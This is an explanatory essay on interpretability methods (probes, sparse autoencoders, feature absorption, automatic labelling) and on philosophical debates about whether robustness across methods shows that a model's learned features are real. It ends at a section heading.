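# Robustness and invariance tests for claims about what a model represents

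## How researchers look for concepts inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a trained neural network. They search the network's internal numbers for patterns and name them, for example "French text", "deception" or "Golden Gate Bridge". A named pattern may reflect something real about the model, or it may be a by-product of the search, since another method, or a second run of the same one, might have found different patterns. Researchers use robustness and invariance tests to try to tell which. They change something that should not matter, such as the method, its settings or the wording of the input, and check whether the pattern is still there.

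### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. This list, treated as a vector, is called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in this research, an activation has 2,304 numbers. Image models compute activations too, one for each patch of the picture. The later layers work only from activations, so any information about the text that affects the model's answer must be in them in some form.

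Researchers can look for concepts in single neurons, each of which holds one number. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as curves in an image, but many respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models the clean ones seem to be rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) instead treated concepts as directions, which are fixed combinations of many numbers. Some well-known evidence for this comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction. If this holds in general, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. Another reason to expect concepts to be directions is that a neuron in the next layer computes a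 weighted sum, so it can pick out a concept that lies along a direction in a single step.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses models in which days, months and years form circles in a plane, which cannot be reduced to one direction with a strength. This interpretation is disputed, since several ordinary directions squeezed into one layer can also produce a circle. Most search methods still assume that concepts are represented as directions.

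A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably deals with more than 2,304 concepts. If the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks make use of this. They trained a network to compress five quantities into two numbers and then recover them. When the quantities were usually nonzero, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, using directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions is said to use superposition.

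Because the directions overlap, the presence of one concept also looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, an effect called interference. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which a single number stores two features as the first minus the second. A value of 1 means that only the first is present, −1 that only the second is, and 0 that neither is. The scheme fails when both are present, because they cancel to 0, but if each appears independently in one input out of a hundred, that happens only once in ten thousand. Recovering the features takes a nonlinear rule that keeps positive values for the first feature and flips the sign of negative values for the second. A linear readout never accounts for more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. An activation can therefore contain a concept that a linear method detects poorly.

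### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who know what they are looking for can train a linear probe. They collect activations for inputs with known answers, such as words that do and do not start with L. Then they fit one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is positive for one group and negative for the other. High accuracy on new words shows that the information is there in linearly readable form, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that even networks with random weights make many properties of their input readable this way.

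A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no list of concepts. It is a small separate network that learns, from a great many activations at one layer, to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is its dictionary. For an activation x, the encoder computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = Dz + c.

Here z has one entry for each latent (a unit of the SAE), which gives that latent's strength on this input. E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. A latent is active when its entry is above zero. Column j of D is the direction of latent j, so the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus the constant c. The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the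 width. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 latents for every number in the activation, or 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B.

In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With more directions than dimensions, there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum, and the penalty favours sums with few, weak terms. Even so, SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The loss has no term for what the latents mean or for how the model later uses x.

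The common designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. The original ReLU design sets negative entries to zero and relies on a penalty in the loss for further sparsity. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest entries for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch, k per activation on average, so that one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes values below it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary.

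### One activation, worked through

A toy example with two numbers per activation can illustrate these tools, using invented values throughout. Suppose the activation for "lamp" is x = (2.2, 1.6).

A probe for "starts with L" has weights (0.5, 1) and constant −1.5. For activations (2.2, 1.6), it computes 0.5 × 2.2 + 1 × 1.6 − 1.5 = 1.2. The result is positive, so the probe classifies the input as starting with L.

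A ReLU SAE for the same layer has three latents, one more than the space's two dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), and their labels are "object", "starts with L" and "action". The encoder's weights for them are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 0), and the constants are zero. For x, these weights give 1, 2 and −2.2, and the ReLU turns the last into 0. The decoder adds 1 × (1, 0) to 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.2, 1.6), which is exactly x, though a real SAE would leave some error.

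Ablation means removing a direction's contribution from the activation to see how the output changes. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from x leaves (1, 0). The probe's sum drops to −1, so the probe no longer detects an L, but this only shows that the probe and the latent agree. To test whether the model uses the contribution, the experimenter gives its later layers (1, 0) in place of (2.2, 1.6). If the model can then no longer name the first letter of "lamp", its output depended on the removed contribution. Steering instead adds more of the direction to the activation. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to x gives (4.0, 4.0), and the experimenter checks whether the output shifts towards the letter L.

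The first two directions overlap, so measuring x along the second gives 2.6 instead of 2. The extra 0.6 is interference from "object". Removing everything along that direction would therefore remove more than the latent contributed. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) subtract only the latent's own contribution, which is its strength times its direction.

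Ablation can also show how much a component that detects a concept affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on single neurons that respond to French text. Ablating one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

### How a latent gets its label

An SAE produces directions and strengths but does not name them. Dictionaries contain thousands or millions of latents, so language models do most of the naming. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For a given latent, they showed a second language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which it was active, with the relevant tokens marked, and had the model write a short description. A scoring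 model then used the description to sort other snippets into those that activate the latent and those that do not. Descriptions that led to more accurate sorting received higher scores.

A latent's label depends on which snippets are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to produce a precise description that misses the weaker cases, while using examples from the whole range can produce one too broad to be useful. Some latents have no neat description based on their input. One in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple pattern in the preceding text explained when it was active. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that suits such latents. It compares the latent's direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next word and lists the words that match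 best.

Small differences in label scores mean little on their own. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the random draw of example snippets accounted for 59% of the variance in one common score on the small model Pythia-160M, compared with less than 7% for the design of the SAE.

This process labels latents. A latent is a learned direction together with the rule for when it is active, whereas a feature is something that the model itself represents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) make much the same distinction in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, where a feature is a concept that the model operates on and a latent is a learned direction that may encode one. The distinction matters because a latent might not encode a feature. This is easy to miss because many papers, including that of Paulo and colleagues, use "feature" for the units of the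 SAE. Researchers also disagree on exactly what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, then as any property that humans can understand, and finally leaned towards any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they called slightly circular.

### Splitting and absorption

Two well-known SAE phenomena show how much latents can differ from features. In one, feature splitting, a concept that has a single latent in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens that start with an uppercase L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase one. This split does little harm, since both labels are true and the two latents together cover the concept. But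 in an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a "punctuation" latent splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, which leaves the dictionary with no latent for punctuation in general, though the model may well use that concept.

Absorption is a worse problem. For example, a latent that seems to stand for "starts with L" is active on nearly every such word, but not on "lion". A more specific "lion" latent is active instead, and its direction includes the "starts with L" direction along with the other features of lions.

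Absorption can lower the sparsity penalty in an SAE's loss. The post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes an SAE trained on artificial activations with four known features, all at right angles to each other. One feature was present in 25% of inputs. A second was present in 5%, and only when the first was too, just as "lion" always comes with an initial L. When both had strength 1, a single latent was active, at strength 1.42. Two separate latents would have incurred a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reproduces their sum just as accurately with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, so the loss is lower than if the SAE represented the two features separately.

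Chanin and colleagues found the same absorption in a real model. One latent for Gemma-2-2B tracked "starts with S" well but was inactive on the token "short", although a linear probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction aligned with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction before ablating it. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

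Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely off. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, reports that the general latent often stays weakly active while other latents compensate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and concluded that they overlap with the general concept without lying inside it, so the usual picture of a specific concept nested inside a general one may be too simple. Shi and colleagues report that a different design, the Matryoshka SAE, cut the absorption rate for first letters in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less variance.

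Automatic labelling is poorly suited to detecting this. The describing model receives only snippets on which the latent is active, which all start with S, so the exceptions are left out. The scoring model would catch "short" only if the word happened to be in its sample. The label "starts with S" therefore fits its examples and scores well, and someone who took it at face value would wrongly conclude that the model does not register the S in "short", when the gap is in the dictionary.

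Labels can score highly even when the SAE's dictionary is not fully learned. Korznikov and colleagues held parts of their SAEs at or near random values throughout training, and the labels still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. A label can therefore fit its examples while describing the dictionary rather than the model. It is still unclear what further evidence would show that a latent corresponds to a feature.

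## Robustness as a reason to believe that something is real

To decide whether a result reflects the world or the method that produced it, scientists in many fields often try to get the same result in another way. Philosophers of science call a result robust if scientists can reach it in several independent ways, and they have argued since the 1960s about how much robustness proves. The question also arises for a latent that turns up under several methods, but the arguments are older than SAEs and come mostly from biology, physics and economics.

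### False models that share a result

The modern discussion goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, whose *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) starts from a practical problem. A faithful model of several species that evolve while they compete and eat one another might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime. Nobody could solve the equations, and a solution would be too complicated for a reader to understand. Biologists therefore simplify. Even their most flexible models contain artificial assumptions, so it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology in the model or from the simplifications.

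Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. When such models gave similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem. He summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", a phrase philosophers still quote.

One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live under a broad range of conditions and tend to keep several genetic types. In his first model, the environment has two states, and success falls off in the same way for every type as conditions move away from its optimum. In another, conditions vary continuously, and the curve of success can take any shape as long as the area under it stays the same. Both models leave out genetics and only show which population would do best. Levins therefore added a model with one gene in two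 variants to see whether inheritance would allow such a population, and the result also supported the claim.

He also gave an example of a theorem that is not robust, namely that a high rate of increase leads to a smaller population on average. It follows from the logistic equation

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r its rate of increase and K the number the environment can support. It also follows from a rather different model, with many predators and prey and no K. Levins still did not accept it as a biological fact. In both cases a high r speeds up growth when the population is small, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is too large. Nobody intended that second effect when they defined r, and it may not hold in nature. Adding a term −px for outside predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so if p is 0.1, doubling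 r from 0.5 to 1 raises it from 0.8K to 0.9K. The two original models had agreed because they shared a questionable assumption.

### Many ways to reach the same thing

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to every way of finding things out, including experiments, instruments and the human senses. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traced it back as far as Aristotle. His robustness analysis has four steps, which Eronen (2015), in *Robustness and Reality*, quotes:

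1. Examine several independent ways to derive, identify or measure something.
2. Look for what stays the same across them.
3. Determine how far the agreement extends and what conditions it depends on.
4. Explain any cases where it breaks down.

A failure to agree is therefore also informative, because its explanation may reveal where the result came from.

Wimsatt supported the method with a short calculation, which Schupbach (2018) sets out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Suppose that n methods give the same result, that each has a probability p of being wrong, and that their errors are independent. The result is false only if all n methods are wrong, which has probability pⁿ. Since p is less than 1, each further method makes this probability smaller. Three methods that are each wrong 20% of the time are all wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). For ten such methods,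 the probability is about one in ten million, even though none is very reliable on its own.

The chance that an agreed result is false depends on both the chance that all the methods err and how plausible the result was to begin with. Suppose a biologist gives a structure a 10% chance of existing, and each method gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whether or not the structure exists. One "yes" raises the chance to 31%, and three independent ones raise it to 88%. Eronen notes that the methods also have to be right more often than not. If each were wrong 60% of the time, three independent "yes" answers would lower a 50% chance to 23%.

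### Errors with a common cause

The calculation changes a great deal if the methods share a fault. Suppose again that each of three methods errs 20% of the time, but that half of each method's errors come from one fault common to all three, such as a chemical that damages every sample. The fault occurs 10% of the time, and then all three methods err together. In the remaining 90% of cases each method errs independently, with probability 0.111, which keeps its total at 20%. The probability that all three err is

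0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101.

This is about 10%, over twelve times the figure for independent methods. Adding more methods with the same fault hardly helps, because the chance can never fall below 10%. A fourth such method lowers it from 10.1% to 10.0%, while a fourth method that also errs 20% of the time but lacks the fault lowers it to 2%. For the biologist who began at 10%, three "yes" answers from methods with the shared fault raise the chance that the structure exists to only 41%, compared with 88% with independent methods.

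Methods can agree because they share a fault, which can be hard to notice. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, calls such agreement "pseudo-robustness" and gives IQ tests as an example. Test designers had used agreement with older tests as a reason to include questions in newer ones, so the tests were not independent, even when they had no question in common. Agreement between their scores was therefore weaker evidence of validity than it seemed. Wimsatt concludes more generally that two methods can have related errors even when they look physically unrelated. Their independence is a further hypothesis, which may be false.

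### Theorems and things

Eronen separates two ideas that are often both called robustness. In derivational robustness, modellers derive one theorem from many models, as Levins did. In multiple accessibility, scientists detect, measure or produce one thing in many ways.

The classic case of multiple accessibility is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of atoms. In 1913 he pointed out that thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, gave much the same answer. Agreement on a number is harder to dismiss than agreement on a "yes", because two methods that both get a yes-or-no question wrong will always agree, whereas thirteen faulty measurements would usually give thirteen different values. A shared fault could explain Perrin's result only if it pushed all thirteen measurements towards the same wrong number.

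Eronen argues against treating derivational robustness as a special case of multiple accessibility, with models in place of instruments. Models of the same system usually share their main assumptions, so it is doubtful that they are independent enough. Deriving a theorem again also gives no new contact with the phenomenon, and the result is a theorem, not an entity or a property. Even defenders of derivational robustness agree that it cannot by itself show that something exists.

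To define multiple accessibility, Eronen starts from Wimsatt's definition of robustness, on which things are robust if people can detect, measure, derive, define or produce them, "or the like", in a variety of independent ways. Eronen finds this too vague. In his version, something is robust for a scientific community at a given time to the extent that it is detectable, measurable, derivable, producible or explanatory in a variety of independent ways. He adds "explanatory", which means roughly that the thing appears in the community's explanations or models. He drops "definable" because biologists have several definitions of a gene, which pick out different things, and having several definitions does nothing to show that genes are real. He also makes robustness a matter of degree and relative to what a community can do at the time. None of the five kinds of access is necessary. For example,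 nobody can produce a supernova, but astronomers can observe one in several ways.

On Eronen's account, the more robust a thing is, the stronger the grounds for believing that it is real, but being robust is not the same as being real. Physicists have many more ways to detect electrons now than in the late nineteenth century, but electrons have not become more real. Most philosophers would reject the idea that some things are more real than others, while everyone accepts that some beliefs have better support than others. A robust thing may also turn out not to exist, which would be impossible if robustness were the same as reality.

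His main example comes from research on the eye. In 1969 the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and William Levick described some odd cells in the cat's retina whose firing rose steadily with brightness. They had identified three of them among hundreds of cells, all with the same technique, and thought it risky to call them a distinct type. Much later, other researchers found rare cells in the mammalian retina that contain their own light-sensitive pigment and respond to light even when experimenters block all signals from the rods and cones, the eye's ordinary receptors. These are very probably the cells that Barlow and Levick saw. Researchers can now stain the cells for the pigment, record from them in several ways, knock out the relevant genes, and use the cells to explain how the body clock keeps time with day and night. This range of evidence gives scientists good grounds to believe that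 the cells are real, which they did not have in 1969.

Robustness is not the only possible reason to believe that something is real. Eronen allows that a single method might be so reliable that nobody needs another. He also points out that most philosophers think conscious experience is real, although each person accesses it directly rather than through several independent methods. So something that isn't robust may still be real. His account is also compatible with theories of what makes something real. For example, a philosopher could hold that real things are those with causal powers, and use robustness as evidence that a particular thing is real.

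### Whether agreement between models is evidence

The best-known objection to Levins came from Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober in 1993. They took him to be proposing that biologists could confirm claims about the world by examining models instead of data. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) reconstructs their argument. If a biologist knows that at least one model in a set is true, anything that follows from all of them is also true. If all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, a shared result may still be false. But biologists compare models because all of them are idealised, so the method seems to fail where they need it. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023), a survey of the debate, adds another of Orzack and Sober's worries, that a result may be robust only because of something the modelling frameworks share, rather than because of anything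 in the world.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) objected to sorting models into true and false, since most are partly both. Each of his models combines a common core C, which may be true, with a variable part A, which biologists add for convenience or because it holds in some cases. Suppose C implies a result R when combined with A₁, with A₂, and so on. If the variable parts cover every possibility, C implies R on its own. If they cover only a wide range, biologists can be more confident that C usually leads to R. The method also requires observation, which biologists use to choose the core and later to test the core's predictions.

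Weisberg gives a more detailed answer, based on a result called the Volterra principle. The simplest model of N prey and P predators is

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP.

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, a the rate at which predators catch them, b the rate at which predators turn their catch into offspring, and m the death rate of the predators. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a for the predators and N = m/(ab) for the prey. The number of predators per prey is rb/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so this ratio falls and the prey gain relative to the predators. For example, if r is 1 and b and m are both 0.5, the ratio is 1. A pesticide that lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7 reduces it to about 0.57.

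The principle still holds when modellers limit how many prey the environment can support, and when they also limit how many prey one predator can catch. Other properties of the simple model are less robust. Its populations rise and fall forever, by an amount that depends only on the starting numbers, but a slight change to the equations removes this behaviour.

Modellers then look for the structure that produces the shared result. In this case, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, while the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The robust theorem is that, other things being equal, if a system has this structure, a general pesticide will favour the prey. According to Weisberg, comparing models identifies this conditional but does not confirm it. Its support comes from earlier evidence that such equations can represent populations, which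 he calls low-level confirmation. To apply the theorem to sharks and cod, a biologist must first give reasons to think that they have the structure and that nothing else interferes. Weisberg therefore concedes a good deal to Orzack and Sober, since none of the empirical support comes from comparing models.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, also deny that comparing models is a form of empirical confirmation, but they think it makes conclusions more reliable. If a result survives when modellers replace one false assumption with another, they have less reason to think that the first assumption produced it. On this view, only the false assumptions have to be independent of each other, not the whole models. One of their examples is a theorem in economics that businesses cluster together when economies of scale are high, market power is strong and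 transport is cheap. In one version, the cost of transport rises in a straight line with distance. In another, part of each shipment melts on the way, as if the goods were icebergs. Both versions include the realistic assumption that longer journeys cost more. Their false assumptions differ, and economists had no prior reason to expect these to affect the result in the same way.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected that modellers never manage to replace all their false assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept this but think it asks too much, because only reality itself would pass such a test. They reply that confidence in a theorem comes in degrees and grows as different researchers vary more of the assumptions. They acknowledge, however, that robustness gives no reason to believe the result unless the core assumptions already have support.

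Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* responds to a 2025 paper in which McLoone, Orzack and Sober point out that if R follows from a model, the statement that it does is a logical truth. In standard probability theory, learning a logical truth cannot change how likely anything is, so another derivation should add no support for R. Lehtinen replies that this applies only to someone who already knows everything that follows from their beliefs. Modellers do not know in advance whether R still follows without a given assumption, and finding out can reasonably change their confidence. He agrees that any gain in confidence is not empirical unless other evidence connects the models to the world.

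This objection largely does not apply to multiple accessibility. Each of Perrin's measurements was an observation, so their agreement was empirical evidence. But multiple accessibility still depends on the measurements being independent in some sense, and philosophers disagree about which sense.

### What makes a method different enough

Schupbach argues that the usual definitions of independence do not fit the best examples of robustness. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving about in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation as causes, then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants and in powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx. Later researchers varied the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Einstein explained it as an effect of moving molecules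 in the liquid, and Perrin used the whole series of experiments to argue that the molecules do move this way.

The results of the experiments with pollen and powdered minerals, both in water, are not independent, because seeing the motion in pollen makes it more likely that one will see it in minerals. The experiments also fail Wimsatt's requirement that their errors be independent, since both would be misleading if something about the water or the way of suspending the particles caused the motion. Under another definition, each result need only support the hypothesis as much as it would if the other result were unknown. Brown's experiments with different kinds of pollen do not meet this definition either, because each new kind adds less support than the one before. Schupbach thinks that requiring only partial independence does not solve the problem, because some of the most useful experiments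 are not even close to independent.

He proposes that a new method counts as diverse if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier methods left standing. The new method's result must be likely if the favoured hypothesis is true and unlikely if the rival is true. In Brown's time, one rival was that a vital force in living matter moved the pollen. Powdered stone should then have stayed still, but it moved, so the vital force was no longer a good explanation. The two experiments needed to differ only in the kind of particle used.

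The amount of support depends on how plausible the rival explanation was and how well it fitted the earlier results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the pollen experiments a physicist gives a 30% chance to movements within the liquid, 50% to a vital force and 20% to all other explanations. Stone dust should move if the liquid hypothesis is true, should stay still if the vital force hypothesis is true, and has an even chance of moving under the other explanations. When the dust moves, the probability of the liquid hypothesis rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If she had instead tried another kind of pollen, which a vital force would also have moved, the probability would have risen only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 33%.

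Schupbach also covers rival explanations that could both be true. A vital force and movements in the liquid could both exist, but once one of them accounts for the motion, the motion gives no further reason to believe in the other. Ruling out the vital force then restores the support that the liquid hypothesis had lost to its rival.

This also explains the calculation with the shared fault. The fault is a rival explanation of why the methods agree, and only a fourth method without it can rule it out, even if that method is no more accurate overall. Researchers therefore need to choose the next method by asking what could have produced the agreement if the result were false.

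Schupbach's proposal rules out only specific rivals, so a rival that nobody has thought of may survive every test. In the stone dust example, the unnamed explanations still have a 25% chance at the end. Schupbach's calculations also assume that the new method is almost certain to give the expected result if the favoured hypothesis is true. Lehtinen thinks this is plausible only when the new method differs so little from the old ones that people already expect the difference not to matter. When they are unsure about the new method, a positive result may still support the hypothesis, but it is no longer guaranteed to eliminate rivals cleanly.

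### The bacterial mesosome

Robustness can also mislead, at least for a time. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-like membrane structures, which biologists named mesosomes and took to be a new part of the cell. The structures seemed fairly robust because they appeared under a variety of treatments. Biologists now widely regard them as an artefact of preparing the bacteria for the microscope.

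Wimsatt compares two accounts of how biologists found out that mesosomes were produced by preparation and were not real parts of cells. Nicolas Rasmussen emphasises that the size and number of mesosomes changed with the method of preparation in ways that did not suit a real part of a cell. On this account, biologists relied partly on theory about how such parts ought to behave. Sylvia Culp followed the dispute over a longer period and argued that biologists rejected mesosomes because they were not robust. Support for them as natural structures stopped growing, while independent evidence that preparation caused them continued to accumulate. By the mid-1980s, researchers knew how to produce mesosomes and how to avoid them. They also had strong evidence that mesosomes formed when preparation made the cell's nuclear material contract, which pulled the attached membrane inwards. Damaging the membrane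 made mesosomes more common, and breaking its connections to the nuclear material made them rarer.

Culp's account fits Wimsatt's four steps well, because biologists found the conditions under which the result changed and then explained the change. It also fits Schupbach's proposal, since varying the preparation tested the rival explanation directly. But the account is less reassuring for scientists who have only the early results, because they could not tell from the agreement among several treatments that those treatments shared a fault. Mesosomes also remained reproducible. Researchers could produce them reliably, which was good evidence that something real happened to the membrane during preparation, but they were wrong to think that it also happened in living bacteria.

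Robert Hudson denies that robustness explains how scientists decide whether something is real. Eronen reports that Hudson's book *Seeing Things* (2014) examines several apparent cases of robustness and argues that scientists were persuaded by finding one sufficiently reliable process, not by the agreement of several. Eronen treats this as a challenge for a fuller theory to address rather than a refutation. The two views overlap, because comparing methods is one way to learn which of them is reliable. Wimsatt describes how scientists, once they accept that a thing exists, use the differences between their methods to calibrate each against the others.

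Eronen also acknowledges that methods sometimes conflict, and that philosophers have no agreed way to weigh the conflicting results. It can also be unclear whether different methods have detected the same thing. In the retina case, researchers matched the old cells to the new ones by their rarity, slow response and firing pattern, and even that match is very likely rather than certain.

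## The view that features which recur across methods belong to the model

Realists about features think that a trained model has features whether or not anyone looks for them, and that a latent that recurs across varied methods probably corresponds to one. On this view, "starts with S" was a variable in Gemma-2-2B's computation before anyone trained an SAE on the model, and the SAE that missed the S in "short" was wrong about that variable. Chanin and colleagues could recognise the mistake only because they had other evidence of the variable from a probe, an ablation and the model's own spelling. Realists therefore rely on the kind of agreement that Wimsatt and Eronen describe, and they also have an argument from success.

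### The no-miracles argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific realism were false. Theories such as relativity accurately predict new cases, which would be an enormous coincidence if the theories were far from the truth. It is more reasonable to believe that they are roughly true and that the unseen things they mention, such as electrons, exist.

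Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this argument twice. They first apply it to the neural network, which takes the place of the theory. The network compresses its training data and makes predictions about new data well enough to play Go or write code. They think this success would be miraculous if nothing inside the network corresponded to the structure of the data, and so of the world. They conclude that a successful network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over learned representations, and that researchers should be "realists about features, as variables of computation".

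The second application is to a researcher's account of the network. Such an account could give the right outputs and still describe the wrong procedure, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi set two conditions. The account must predict the activations at each layer, and those activations must be representations. They use the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's test for representations, which requires that the activations carry information about a property, that the model use that information, and that a researcher be able to make the model treat one input as another by swapping the information in. An account that met both conditions could be wrong about the model's procedure only by a strange coincidence. Their example of a good account describes a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. They acknowledge that other accounts do worse layer by layer, and that replacing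 part of the model's computation with these accounts noticeably changes its performance.

### How much success proves

The first application gives little support to any particular latent. A network that writes working code must keep track of a lot of information, but it may not represent that information as directions, and even if it does, an SAE may not find them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that anyone who uses an SAE already assumes that features are sparse and linear. The TopK and JumpReLU designs add the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Several SAEs could find the same features because they share these assumptions.

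It is also unclear whether success shows that an internal variable is about anything. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) objects that many interpretability methods assume more about this than has been established, which makes their claims hard to falsify. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) replaces an earlier no-miracles argument by the same authors with a weaker one. The weaker argument supports only "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were about something, and even anti-realists can accept it. A realist could accept this weaker conclusion and still say that the model has the variable. But calling the variable "deception" is a claim about what it is about, so it needs the stronger conclusion.

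The best-known problem with the argument is the base rate. Success proves little about a claim that was unlikely to begin with, and nobody knows what share of latents match features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a version by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that deals with this by taking into account how often theories in a field succeed. For latents, a researcher would count how many pass some test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent passes 90% of the time if it matches a feature and 10% of the time if it does not. If 30% of all latents pass, the share x that match features satisfies

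0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.3,

so x is 25%, and passing raises a latent's chance of matching a feature to 75%.

This repair depends on the 10%, the figure sceptics dispute. If latents that match nothing passed 80% of the time, passing would raise the chance that a latent matches something from 25% to only 27%. Label scores seem to be roughly this weak as a test, since Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same scores from SAEs with parts held at or near random values. The argument therefore has force only for tests that artefacts usually fail. It may also be weaker in a young field. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, concludes that the argument's force depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are, and interpretability researchers have gone through several SAE designs in a few years.

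### Consistency as a condition for science

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for a more basic requirement, that SAEs trained separately on the same data should learn the same dictionary. The strict version requires every direction in one dictionary to have a partner in the other, in any order, that differs at most in length or sign.

Their reasons are mostly practical. If a second run produces different latents, other researchers cannot replicate a finding about a latent from the first. Researchers also have to label each new dictionary from scratch, whereas they could match consistent latents across runs and gradually improve the labels. Consistency matters even more when a group trains an SAE on private data and releases only the dictionary and its labels. Outsiders cannot check the labels against the data, but consistency would at least show them that the latents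 were not accidents of one run. Song and colleagues add that people who use latents to steer a model, remove a bias or make the model unlearn something already assume that those latents are definite and stable. Researchers who hope to find a complete and unique list of a model's features make the same assumption.

This is a good case for treating consistency as necessary, but not as sufficient. In Schupbach's terms, a new seed can rule out only the rival explanation that the SAE's random starting weights produced the latent. Song and colleagues claim only that a recurring latent is more likely to be a stable pattern learned from the data. Such a pattern could appear in every dictionary even if the model never used it. Realists therefore need agreement between methods that differ in more than their seed.

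### Construct validity

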